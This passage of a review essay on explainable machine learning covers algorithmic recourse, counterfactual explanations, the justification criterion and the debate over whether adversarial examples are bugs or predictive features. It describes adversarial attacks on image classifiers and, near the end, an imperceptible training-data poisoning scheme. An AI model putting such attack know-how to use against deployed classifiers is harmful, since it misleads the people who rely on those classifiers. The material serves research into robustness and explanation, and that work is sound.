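A programmer who only wants an interview might still prefer the easier advice. König and colleagues reply that an employer who promised to honour it would be committing to misclassify people, and that without such a promise the programmer's effort may not lead to an interview. They want explanations that are true to the classifier to remain available alongside improvement-focused advice, because people need them to contest a decision, such as one based on a spurious link between infection and country of origin.

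### Advice that stops working once people follow it

Recourse can also change the data used to train the next classifier. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) returns to the example of the programmers. Some tools make daily contributions to GitHub automatically. If many applicants follow the advice to be more active by using such tools, activity will no longer indicate skill. The employer's next classifier will then give activity no weight and reject the applicants who followed the advice.

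König, Fokkema and colleagues simulated this with several artificial datasets and a real one on first-year college grades, for which they borrowed a causal graph from earlier work. They retrained each classifier on a mixture of old records and records of people who had followed the advice. In the college data, the acceptance rate among these people fell by nearly 80% for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, but did not fall for improvement-focused recourse. They had again made effects of the outcome easier to change than its causes, so we can infer little about real colleges from the size of the drop.

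They also prove that advice to change only causes can fail. In their example, half of the applicants have a degree, and 55% of these are qualified. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, and the classifier accepts them. Among applicants without a degree, only the qualified 45% are active, and the classifier rejects the others. Only 10 of every 55 rejected applicants would become qualified by getting a degree. Once they all have degrees, nothing in their features distinguishes them from the original graduates. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share among people with degrees drops from 55% to about 43%, and the retrained classifier rejects everyone with a degree.

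This example is less damaging to improvement-focused recourse than it looks. The individual version would estimate the chance of success at 10/55, or 18%, and so would not recommend the degree at any reasonable level of confidence. The version that uses only the causal graph would estimate it at 55%, the average for everybody, and so would recommend the degree if the target were 50%, but not if a more cautious target above 55% were used.

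Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, adjust the classifier as well as the advice. They assume that people respond to a scoring rule by making the changes that raise their score most for the effort, and that a causal model shows how these changes affect the true outcome. A lender retrains the rule on the results and people respond to the new rule, repeating until retraining no longer changes it. Avasarala and colleagues prove that this process converges if people do not respond too strongly. On credit data, taking causes into account produced rules that gave people less reason to game them. However, the lender has to know the causal model.

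Causal knowledge does not help when there are too few places. If a bank can fund 100 loans and 300 rejected applicants all become excellent borrowers, at least 200 of them will still be rejected. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that widespread recourse can raise the score needed for acceptance even if the scoring model stays the same. Jabbari therefore chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. Personal targets can make the advice more reliable, but following it then takes more effort. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) also plans for later rounds of applications, in which improved applicants and strong newcomers compete for the same places.

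### When nobody knows the causes

One objection is that a bank hardly ever has a correct causal model. Karimi and colleagues concede that the true model is "rarely known". In 2022, König and colleagues added that hidden factors influencing several features at once are difficult to test for. All their experiments assumed correct causal knowledge.

Both groups reply that all advice depends on causal assumptions, whether or not the adviser states them. A bank that presents an ordinary counterfactual as advice assumes that the features do not affect one another, or that people can keep everything else in their lives the same without effort. König and colleagues write that "guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible". This is a good reply to anyone who prefers ordinary counterfactuals as advice, but a guessed causal model can still be wrong. A bank that wrongly believed it was in the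 first budget world would confidently give useless advice.

A more practical reply is to allow for the uncertainty. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) assumes that the bank knows which features affect which, but not the exact equations. The method searches for an action whose average score, across many equations that fit the data, exceeds 0.5 by a safety margin. The margin is a chosen multiple of the score's standard deviation, so it grows as the action's effect becomes less certain.

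Often the bank will not know the causal graph either. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank cannot tell from its data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each assumption fails if the other is true. If the applicant changes both savings and debt, which takes slightly more effort, the classifier approves the application either way. Li and colleagues therefore search for one action that works under every graph compatible with the data.

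An action that succeeds under every possible causal graph may not exist, so Li and colleagues also tried requiring success under only some of the graphs. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, the strict method found advice for 341 people, and it worked, meaning that the classifier's decision changed, for 251 of them. The relaxed method found advice for 436 people but worked for only 184. The number of people who would have acted on the advice without success rose from 90 to 252, which is a strong argument for sometimes giving no advice. These figures do not measure how many people would have had a better outcome. Li and colleagues also take the set of possible graphs as given, whereas a bank would have to estimate it.

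For some features, a bank could test by experiment whether a change helps people repay. It could offer a budgeting course to a random half of its new borrowers and see whether more of them repay than in the other half. It could not as easily assign degrees or pay rises at random. If the bank does not know what effect a change would have, it can still truthfully tell the applicant that its classifier would have approved someone with a budget. But it should add that it does not know whether starting one would help her repay.

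## Whether a link to labelled data rules out adversarial examples

A lender that only wants to know whether its classifier is right about a changed input can ignore causes, but it still needs the input's true label, which nobody has recorded. The lender can look for a path to a correctly classified training example without knowing that label, but finding one doesn't show that the classifier is right. In an experiment in Laugel's thesis, all 1,000 adversarial examples had such a path.

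### A thousand altered digits

Laugel trained a convolutional neural network on 90% of a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the network classified 99% of the rest correctly. Laugel then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used on their 3s and 7s. The method shifts every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. Laugel limited the change to 0.05, so the altered digits looked almost the same as the originals. The network still put them in a different class.

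The full test for justification needs too many random points to be practical for pictures, so Laugel used a simpler one. Suppose the attack has altered a 3 so that the network now classifies it as an 8. The program finds the nearest training picture of an 8 that the network classifies correctly. It then picks 10,000 random points on the straight line between the two pictures and runs the network on each. Every point is a blend of the two pictures, and one from the middle looks like a double exposure of a 3 and an 8. If the network classifies all 10,000 blends as 8s, the altered 3 counts as justified.

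All 1,000 altered digits passed the straight-line test. This test was stricter than necessary, because the definition of justification also allows winding paths.

Laugel calls the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one attack at one strength, one dataset and one network. The thesis does not report how many digits the attack failed to change, and those it did change were probably already near a decision boundary. The test also checks only 10,000 random points on the line. The largest gap between them is typically about a thousandth of the line's length, and the network could switch to another class inside it. These limitations are good reasons not to conclude that all adversarial examples are justified. They matter much less for the claim that justification does not rule out adversarial examples, since a single connected mistake is enough to establish that.

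### Connected mistakes and isolated correct answers

The definition of justification does not refer to the changed input's true label. Along the line from the altered 3 to the real 8, the network classifies every image as an 8, while the true label changes from 3 to 8, probably with a stretch of unreadable blends in between.

If the true label also stayed the same along the path, the classifier would be right about the changed input. But to check that the label stayed the same, the lender would need the true labels of all the inputs in between, although it originally lacked only one label.

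For the simplest classifiers, we don't need an experiment to show that adversarial examples can be justified. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s adds up weighted pixels, so its decision boundary is flat, and a straight line between two pictures that it classifies as the same numeral never crosses that boundary. Their attack made the classifier misclassify 99% of the digits. All of these mistakes are justified, as long as the classifier gets at least one training picture of each numeral right.

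The lender's approval at an income of €29,000 is unjustified and its approval at €36,000 is justified, but either can be right or wrong.

| Changed income | Justified? | If people on it repay | If people on it default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | No | Right | Wrong |
| 3.6 | Yes | Right | Wrong |

A connection to labelled data is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct answer. It could still be evidence of one, but only if correct answers were connected more often than mistakes. In the digit experiment, every mistake was connected, so correct answers could not have been connected more often.

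### Deep networks tend to have one large region per class

*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) presents evidence against the idea that a deep network's classification regions are made up of many small, separate pieces around the training data. The study used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its program first checks the straight line between two pictures that the network puts in the same class. If the line leaves the class, the program takes the midpoint, makes the smallest change that brings it back into the class, and repeats the procedure on the two halves. It checks each path at points spaced about a ten-thousandth of the original distance apart.

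They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two real photographs, a real photograph and an adversarial example, and a real photograph and random noise that they had altered until the network gave it the same class. The program found a path for every pair. On average, the paths had about ten intermediate points and were only 0.01% longer than a straight line. A path of that length with a single bend in the middle would stray from the straight line by less than 1% of the distance between the pictures.

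Fawzi and colleagues report these figures for CaffeNet and say that three other networks gave similar results. They acknowledge that checking sampled points along a path does not prove that the whole path stays in its class. Their study still covers much of what the digit experiment left out, since it used larger pictures, several networks and an attack aimed at a chosen class.

The regions are connected but not convex, so a straight line between two points in a region can leave it. Fawzi and colleagues found that a random blend of two real photographs from the same class stayed in that class about 80% of the time, and blends of more photographs did so less often. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified pictures of ships stayed in the "ship" class, and that every pair was connected by a path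 of one or more straight lines within the class.

The most recent evidence comes from Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They joined four pictures from one class into a loop, using Fawzi and colleagues' method, and tried to fill the loop with a surface that stays within the class. If a region has a hole through it, like a doughnut, some loops cannot be filled. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet classifiers, including recent types. To check that their method could fail, they ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed when the hole was at least as large as the method's resolution, but missed smaller holes.

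Their loops joined ordinary pictures, not adversarial examples, but the results suggest that these regions have a fairly simple overall shape. That would leave little structure for a criterion based on connection to use. Swaminathan and Akgün point out that a region can be in one piece even though its boundary passes very close to natural images. This describes adversarial examples better than Szegedy and colleagues' word "pockets", if that means isolated regions. The altered 3 is in the same large region as real 8s, and part of that region comes very close to the original 3.

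### Why the paths are easy to find

*Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) suggests that connection is largely an effect of high-dimensional geometry. The paper draws on percolation theory, which studies, for example, whether water can seep through porous rock.

Imagine dividing the space of inputs into tiny cubes, so small that the network's output hardly changes within any of them. Two inputs are connected if one can get from one to the other through neighbouring cubes with the same output. Suppose that each cube independently has a 1% chance of belonging to the class "golf ball". With d features, a cube shares a face with 2d others, so the expected number of neighbours in the class is 0.01 × 2d:

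| Inputs | Features | Neighbouring cubes | Expected neighbours in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan form with two entries | 2 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Handwritten digit | 784 | 1,568 | about 16 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 301,056 | about 3,000 |

With two features, a path usually goes no further than the cube where it starts. With 784 features, a path can continue from a cube in about 16 ways, each of which leads to many more, so part of the class is unlikely to remain cut off.

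Vrabel and colleagues conjecture this for randomly chosen inputs to untrained networks, and sketch a proof. They admit that neighbouring cubes are not independent, but expect their similarity to make connection more likely. A classifier's regions need not be connected, however. One that approves everybody inside a sphere, refuses everybody in a thick shell around it and approves everybody further out has two separate approved regions in any number of dimensions.

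Adversarial vulnerability probably also makes justifying paths easier to find. When a path leaves the class, Fawzi and colleagues' program looks for the smallest change that would bring the midpoint back, just as an attacker does. If tiny changes can move almost any picture into almost any class, the program can repair a path almost anywhere. Justification would then likely be easiest to obtain from the classifiers that are easiest to fool, and some of the pictures along a justifying path may be adversarial examples themselves.

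Vrabel and colleagues also found a connecting path in a network with random weights. They generated two artificial inputs that the network put in the same class with high confidence, and joined them by four straight segments along which its confidence stayed above 99.9%. The network had learned nothing from labelled data, so the connection cannot have come from ground truth. If such a network happened to be right about one training picture, every input connected to that picture would count as justified.

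Swaminathan and Akgün found that one of their networks, before training, put all 10,000 test pictures from a 100-class dataset into a single class. Only a small share of these classifications could be correct, but if the pictures all lie in one connected region, one correctly classified training picture in that region would justify all the mistakes.

### Straight lines reveal more than paths

Real and adversarial pictures are both connected to the data, but the direct routes can differ. In one example using GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, Vrabel and colleagues altered a photograph of a revolver until the network classified it as a golf ball, then looked for a path from it to a photograph of a real golf ball. A path between two real photographs usually needs only one bend to keep the network's confidence high throughout, but the path from the altered revolver needed several.

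They then compared 5,000 pairs of real photographs with 5,000 pairs of a real photograph and an adversarial example. For each pair, they found the point on the straight line between the two images where the network gave the shared class the lowest probability. The median of these lowest probabilities was about 17% for pairs of real photographs and 0.25% for pairs with an adversarial example. At 0.25%, the network almost certainly preferred some other class.

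This differs from the digit experiment, in which every straight line stayed in the class. Laugel always used the nearest suitable training picture, and digits are much simpler than photographs. The attacks also differed, since Vrabel and colleagues' attack pushed a picture towards one chosen class until the network assigned that class high confidence, while the fast gradient sign method only pushes it away from its correct class.

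The type of attack also affected how well a detector built by Vrabel and colleagues worked. The detector records how the network's output changes along the line from a new picture to a reference picture of the predicted class. It uses this record and the network's scores for the new picture to judge whether the picture has been attacked. In tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it ranked an attacked picture as more suspicious than an ordinary one 98% of the time for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 97% for DeepFool, better than five other detectors. For the fast gradient sign method, the figure was 77%, the worst of the six detectors. Lines to known pictures were therefore least useful for detecting the attack that Laugel used. The comparison used standard attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

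Measuring how directly an input is connected to known cases can thus be useful even when knowing that a path exists is not. Another option is to limit where the path may go. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) counts connected regions within a low-dimensional part of the input space, where two regions can be separate even if they are connected through the rest of the space. The number of regions correlates with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. However, the count describes a network as a whole and does not show which individual answers are wrong.

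### What the criterion can still do for tables

Laugel replies that justification is a criterion only for explanations and was never meant to detect adversarial examples. On this view, counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples have different purposes.

This is a fair description of the aim, but the problem remains. Laugel wants a path so that the user can extend their trust from a known case to the counterfactual. The altered 3 shows that this trust can be misplaced, and the lack of any intent to attack does not help a user who receives it as an explanation. Laugel largely accepts this, writing that justification is "not sufficient to define a relevant counterfactual explanation". In the thesis, Laugel also considers using justification to measure how far to trust a prediction, but warns that it may not be enough alone.

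The criterion is more useful for tables than for pictures, because tables have far fewer features and so offer fewer ways to link a counterfactual to labelled data. In Laugel's tests on real tables, most of the cases that random forests and similar classifiers decided had at least one unjustified region nearby, so the criterion does distinguish some counterfactuals from others there.

The lender learns more when a counterfactual fails this test than when it passes. A failure means that no correctly classified case supports the approval, which is a good reason to investigate before offering the counterfactual as advice. Some mistakes would still pass, such as Freiesleben's applicant who falsely claims two more pets and his applicant with 22 pets. Stricter requirements, such as staying close to real data all along the path, might exclude more of them.

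Laugel leaves it to later research to determine whether unjustified answers are wrong more often than justified ones. A lender could begin with test records, whose true labels it knows, and compare the classifier's error rates inside and outside the unjustified regions. But few test records may fall in these regions, even if explainers' answers often do. The lender might then have to approve some applicants with incomes around €29,000 and wait to see whether they repay.

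## Whether adversarial changes are artifacts or real patterns in the data

A counterfactual with no link to correctly classified data may be an artifact, a decision that comes from the classifier's construction or training and has no support in the data. Many researchers thought adversarial changes were artifacts too, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of these changes use patterns that people cannot see but that predict the true labels of new images. Their main evidence was a classifier that learned to recognise ordinary photographs after being trained on adversarial examples with wrong labels.

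### Older accounts

Several explanations of adversarial examples don't require the changes to have anything to do with the true labels. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed them to linearity, which let many small shifts add up in their classifier of 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016, as Freiesleben recounts, that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and attributed them to tilted decision boundaries. If real images lie close to a flat sheet in the space of all possible images, a boundary that cuts the sheet at a shallow angle separates the classes well but stays close to the sheet, so a small step off the sheet can cross the boundary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers another geometric explanation, based on the high dimensionality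 of the sets of images that a network classifies as the same thing.

### Robust and non-robust features

In earlier sections, a feature was one entry of the input, such as income. Ilyas and colleagues use the word for any number that one can calculate from an input, such as how furry a picture looks. Let g be such a feature, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the true label y be +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it is correlated with the true label, so that for some ρ > 0

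E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it stays correlated when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each input, so that for some γ > 0

E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

For example, two features that are weighted sums of pixels may each have a usefulness of 0.5, which makes them equally good at predicting the labels of unaltered pictures. An attacker who may shift every pixel by 0.05 can lower y · g by 0.05 times the total size of the weights. If that total is 4, the attack lowers the feature's usefulness from 0.5 to 0.3 and the feature is robust, but if it is 100, usefulness falls to −4.5 and the feature is non-robust.

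Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for predicting labels, so it does not favor the first feature. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

### Learning from wrong labels

If classifiers do use such features, adversarial changes should contain information about the class they imitate. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

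1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class and altered the pixels slightly until the classifier put the photograph in that class.
3. They replaced the photograph's label with the target class.
4. They trained a new classifier on these altered and relabelled photographs alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

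In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, such as moving every label one place along the list of classes, so that altered images of birds were labeled "cat" and altered images of cats were labeled "deer". The alterations are so small that a person would think the new labels were mistakes.

The table shows how often the classifiers were right about ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10 and from a restricted version of ImageNet.

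| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The 43.7% is lower than the 63.3% but is stronger evidence. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that relied on what people can see would learn to call cats "deer" and so mislabel ordinary cats. A classifier that labels cats correctly is probably using a pattern that step 2 added to the birds labelled "cat". That pattern must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, or it would not help on the test.

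Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial changes can work by altering patterns that predict real labels. This would explain why adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others, since classifiers trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Of the five network designs they compared, those that learned more from the relabelled photographs were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

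### Leaks, copies and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the experiment, and Ilyas's group answered them in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the version with random targets can leak visible information. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them. The attack raises this average slightly, and a new classifier could learn from the difference. Under the fixed rule, all the pictures labelled "cat" would be dogs. The attack could raise their average only from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog, so the leak cannot explain the 43.7%.

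Eric Wallace objected that the second classifier may only be copying the first, which had learned from correct labels. He showed that classifiers can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying useless patterns would not help the second classifier on the test. This is a good reply because Ilyas and colleagues wanted to show that the copied patterns are useful, not that the second classifier discovered them.

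Nakkiran (2019) raised the most important objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by making adversarial examples that contain no such patterns. The attack used ten extra networks, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. At each step, it altered the picture to push the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten at the correct one. If a pattern really predicts cats, the other networks have probably learned it too, so this attack must rely on something peculiar to its target.

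These examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of them had the same effect on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule:

| Attack used to alter the photographs | New classifier gives the true label | New classifier gives the label one place along |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
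| Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the new classifier learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have learned to do from the same photographs. Whether adversarial examples contain useful patterns therefore depends on the attack used to find them.

The first row also qualifies a claim by Engstrom and colleagues that classifiers trained under the fixed rule follow the hidden patterns more than the visible content. In that row, the classifier followed the visible content more, by 40.4% to 23.7%. When Nakkiran limited the overall size of the attack's change instead of the change to each pixel, the classifier followed the hidden patterns more, by 33.2% to 27.3%.

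A second demonstration shows how wrong labels can create an artifact. Nakkiran generated pictures that were either all black or all white, with slight random noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer for almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped the training before it had fitted the wrong labels.

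Ilyas and colleagues never meant to claim that all adversarial examples use real patterns, and they accepted that Nakkiran's do not. The evidence supports their remaining claim that removing flaws like those behind Nakkiran's examples won't get rid of adversarial examples, because some use patterns that are useful on ordinary data.

Their definition of a non-robust feature is weaker. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Goh gives a related example, a feature that counts as useful and non-robust because it mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition allows this, but reply that an attack would flip only the useless part of such a mixture, so a classifier trained on the resulting images would not do well on ordinary photographs. Their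 experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition alone suggests.

### Whether the patterns are useful for anything else

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that predicting labels is not enough to make a feature truly useful, because a meaningless mark can predict a class if it happens to accompany that class in the training data. They propose a stricter test, that the feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

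They used another dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had devised, not the one from the relabelling experiment. For each training photograph, a program starts with an unrelated picture and alters it until a classifier's last internal layer responds to it as it does to the photograph. The altered picture gets the photograph's label. With an ordinary classifier, the altered picture still looks like the unrelated one, so the features it shares with the photograph are mostly non-robust. Using a classifier trained to resist attacks instead produces pictures with robust features.

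Li and colleagues then trained networks on these pictures without labels, using one method that teaches the network to recognise different versions of the same picture, one that teaches it to fill in missing patches, and one that teaches it to remove noise. They added a simple classifier to each network and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also included ordinary training with labels and reported the worst of the four results. On CIFAR-10, the worst result was 0.307 of the normal accuracy for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the figures were 0.134 and 0.672.

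Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning, and "not real features". But learning a faint pattern that makes up a tiny part of the picture barely helps a network fill in missing patches, even if the pattern predicts the label very well. The results show that these patterns are of little use for learning about pictures in general, but they do not contradict the finding that classifiers trained with labels can use them to classify new photographs correctly.

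### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling result on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. They then measured how many adversarial examples are of Nakkiran's kind, which they call adversarial bugs.

For each classifier they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. They measured how far an attack changed the average output of these four, and divided this by the typical difference between real photographs of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also classify the altered photograph differently, and a score near 0 means that the attack exploits a peculiarity of its target. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. The last column is for classifiers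 trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can be changed slightly with little harm.

| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With ordinary training, most of the successful attacks at the smallest size were bugs, but hardly any were at the largest. This suggests that counterfactual explanations of images may often rely on bugs too, because they use the smallest change that alters the classifier's output. The inference is indirect, since the attacks in the table did not look for the smallest possible change, but it fits Laugel's finding for tabular data, where the explainer that stayed closest to the original input also had the lowest share of justified counterfactuals.

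Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of bugs at the smaller sizes, but attackers did not need larger changes than before to alter the patterns that the networks share. So it seems possible to remove many of the artifacts while leaving the predictive patterns in place. Crawford and colleagues add that artifacts and predictive patterns probably lie on a continuum. Their score measures agreement between networks, so a low score is stronger evidence of a bug than a high score is that a pattern predicts true labels.

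The relabelling result also holds for medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the version with random targets on five collections, including tissue samples and chest X-rays. The new classifiers did well above chance on all five, including 59.24% on the tissue samples, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays, where chance is 50%. Goh's leak may account for some of this, since Mouton and colleagues did not use the fixed rule, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

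They also trained classifiers to resist attacks and so to rely mainly on robust features. On the tissue samples this lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%, so the non-robust features had helped the classifier predict the true labels. But when Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, the ordinary classifier's average accuracy fell to 24.89%, and the robust one's only to 45.78%. The non-robust features therefore predict true labels mainly in images from the same source and in the same condition as the training data.

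Fine patterns can also mislead a classifier about images that nobody has altered. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary classifier with a robust one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary classifier was correct on 10.0% of them, and only the robust one on 4.3%. Filtering out fine detail corrected the ordinary classifier's answer for 31.8% of the photographs that only the robust one had got right, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that fine patterns had misled it. Some of these corrections would probably have happened even if fine patterns were not the cause, because the ordinary classifier had got all of these photographs wrong, and almost any disturbance will correct some borderline errors. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group and added about as many others, as one would expect if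 many were borderline.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) take a position between the two sides in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network in superposition stores more features than it has room to keep separate, so they overlap slightly. If the feature "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "cat", but raising all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5. Ordinary pictures activate few features at a time, so the overlaps do little harm until an attacker exploits many of them together.

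In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made networks easier to attack, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, pictures altered by one standard attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary pictures did. They could not vary superposition directly in real networks, so they cannot tell how much of the vulnerability it causes. If they are right, adversarial changes seem to be artifacts of how a network stores information, although the overlapping features are themselves useful. Gorton and Lewis think this usefulness is why a new classifier can learn from the relabelled photographs.

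They also write that researchers still disagree about the basic cause of adversarial examples. It is clearer that some adversarial changes contain patterns that predict true labels and others do not, and that the mixture depends on the classifier, the attack and the size of the change.

### Artifacts that carry information

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that the choice between real patterns and noise leaves out patterns that come from an interaction between an instrument and the world. These can be misleading, but they are informative once understood. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A naive listener might think the horn itself had changed, but somebody who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Buckner calls such patterns artifacts, and thinks that non-robust features may be among them.

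His closest comparison is with the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding up smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps suddenly from one level to another, but the sum overshoots just beside the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without ever removing it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but not how high the signal is. In a heart recording, it could help with timing the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious mistake.

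So far, "artifact" has meant a pattern that comes from the classifier's construction or training and lacks support in the data. Buckner's artifacts also come from the processing, but they can still predict labels. A good test score therefore doesn't rule them out, and knowing that a pattern is an artifact isn't enough to decide whether to use it.

Buckner leaves open whether non-robust features are artifacts or real patterns that people cannot perceive, like the extra colours that some birds see in one another's feathers. He thinks that deciding between these possibilities requires a theory of the artifacts that neural networks produce, including which designs and settings cause which ones. The checkerboard patterns that early image generators left in their pictures are a precedent. Researchers traced them to a particular step in the calculation and could then reduce them.

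Buckner also suggests studying the same data with many different methods, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artifact of any one. Results so far are mixed. Ilyas and colleagues found that several network designs learn the same hidden patterns, which suggests that the patterns are in the data. But Li and colleagues found that the patterns lose most of their usefulness when the learning method changes, which on Buckner's approach is some evidence of an artifact. The four extra networks that Crawford and colleagues trained can't settle this, because they had the same design and training as the attacked classifier and would share any resulting artifacts.

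### Explanations that the labels support and people cannot use

Suppose a physician receives the explanation that a classifier would have labelled an X-ray healthy if the image had contained a certain faint speckle. The speckle may well predict health in thousands of X-rays outside the training data. If so, the explanation is faithful to the classifier and refers to a pattern that the labelled data support, but it means nothing to the physician. Ilyas and colleagues draw the same conclusion, writing that as long as classifiers rely on such features, one cannot expect explanations to be "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". An explainer that showed only recognisable changes would leave out part of what the classifier uses. Training the classifier to ignore such patterns might help, but with a loss of accuracy like the one on the tissue samples.

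Laugel requires a link to the training data because the data represent what the user already knows and trusts, but the physician knows many of the recorded cases and does not know about the speckle. Support in the data can therefore make an explanation more credible without making it easier to understand.

A classifier can be wrong about a particular changed input even when the data support the pattern it relies on. In the relabelling experiment, the altered pictures contain a pattern that predicts cats, but they still show birds. The pattern predicts cats in ordinary photographs because it usually occurs with them, but the attack adds the pattern without adding a cat. The budget example is similar, since budgets could predict repayment without causing it.

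Correct labels may not be enough to teach a classifier the right patterns. Nakkiran points out that the relabelling experiment also works in reverse. An attacker could leave the correct labels in place and alter every training photograph towards another class, too slightly for anyone checking the data by eye to notice. Nakkiran calculates from the original results that a classifier trained on these photographs would put 43.7% of ordinary test photographs in the wrong class that the attacker intended, for example by classifying cats as birds.

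A hospital deciding whether to trust the speckle would therefore learn little from more X-rays taken on the same machine. Mouton and colleagues used artificial blurring and noise, and suggest also testing on independently collected images. If the speckle still predicted health in X-rays from another hospital, the physician would have a better reason to rely on it, but still wouldn't know what it was.

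## Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance

When an explanation points to a speckle in an X-ray, the physician cannot check whether the classifier uses it. To find out how often explainers are right, researchers build datasets in which a planted pattern determines the labels. They then train a classifier and check whether the explanation points to that pattern. Most of these tests evaluate explanations that score each feature, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to the decision.

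### Three meanings of "the truth"

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a classifier trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp on its images. More of the centre's patients have cancer, so the timestamp predicts cancer. One could compare an explanation of this classifier with any of three things:

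- the rule that made the labels, which here depends on the tumour
- the rule that the classifier learned, which may depend on the timestamp
- the region that a person would mark, such as the shadow a radiologist would circle

An explanation that highlights the timestamp may be exactly right about the classifier yet score zero when compared with the tumour or the radiologist's circle. Zhou and colleagues therefore do not accept agreement with human judgement as evidence that an explanation is faithful. People's markings can also differ from the rule that determines the labels. For example, someone asked to mark a bird will probably outline all of it, even if only the beak distinguishes the species.

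Benchmark designers control how the labels are made, but to test an explainer they need to know what the classifier learned. Most of the difficulty is in getting the classifier to learn the rule that produced the labels.

### Making all other evidence useless

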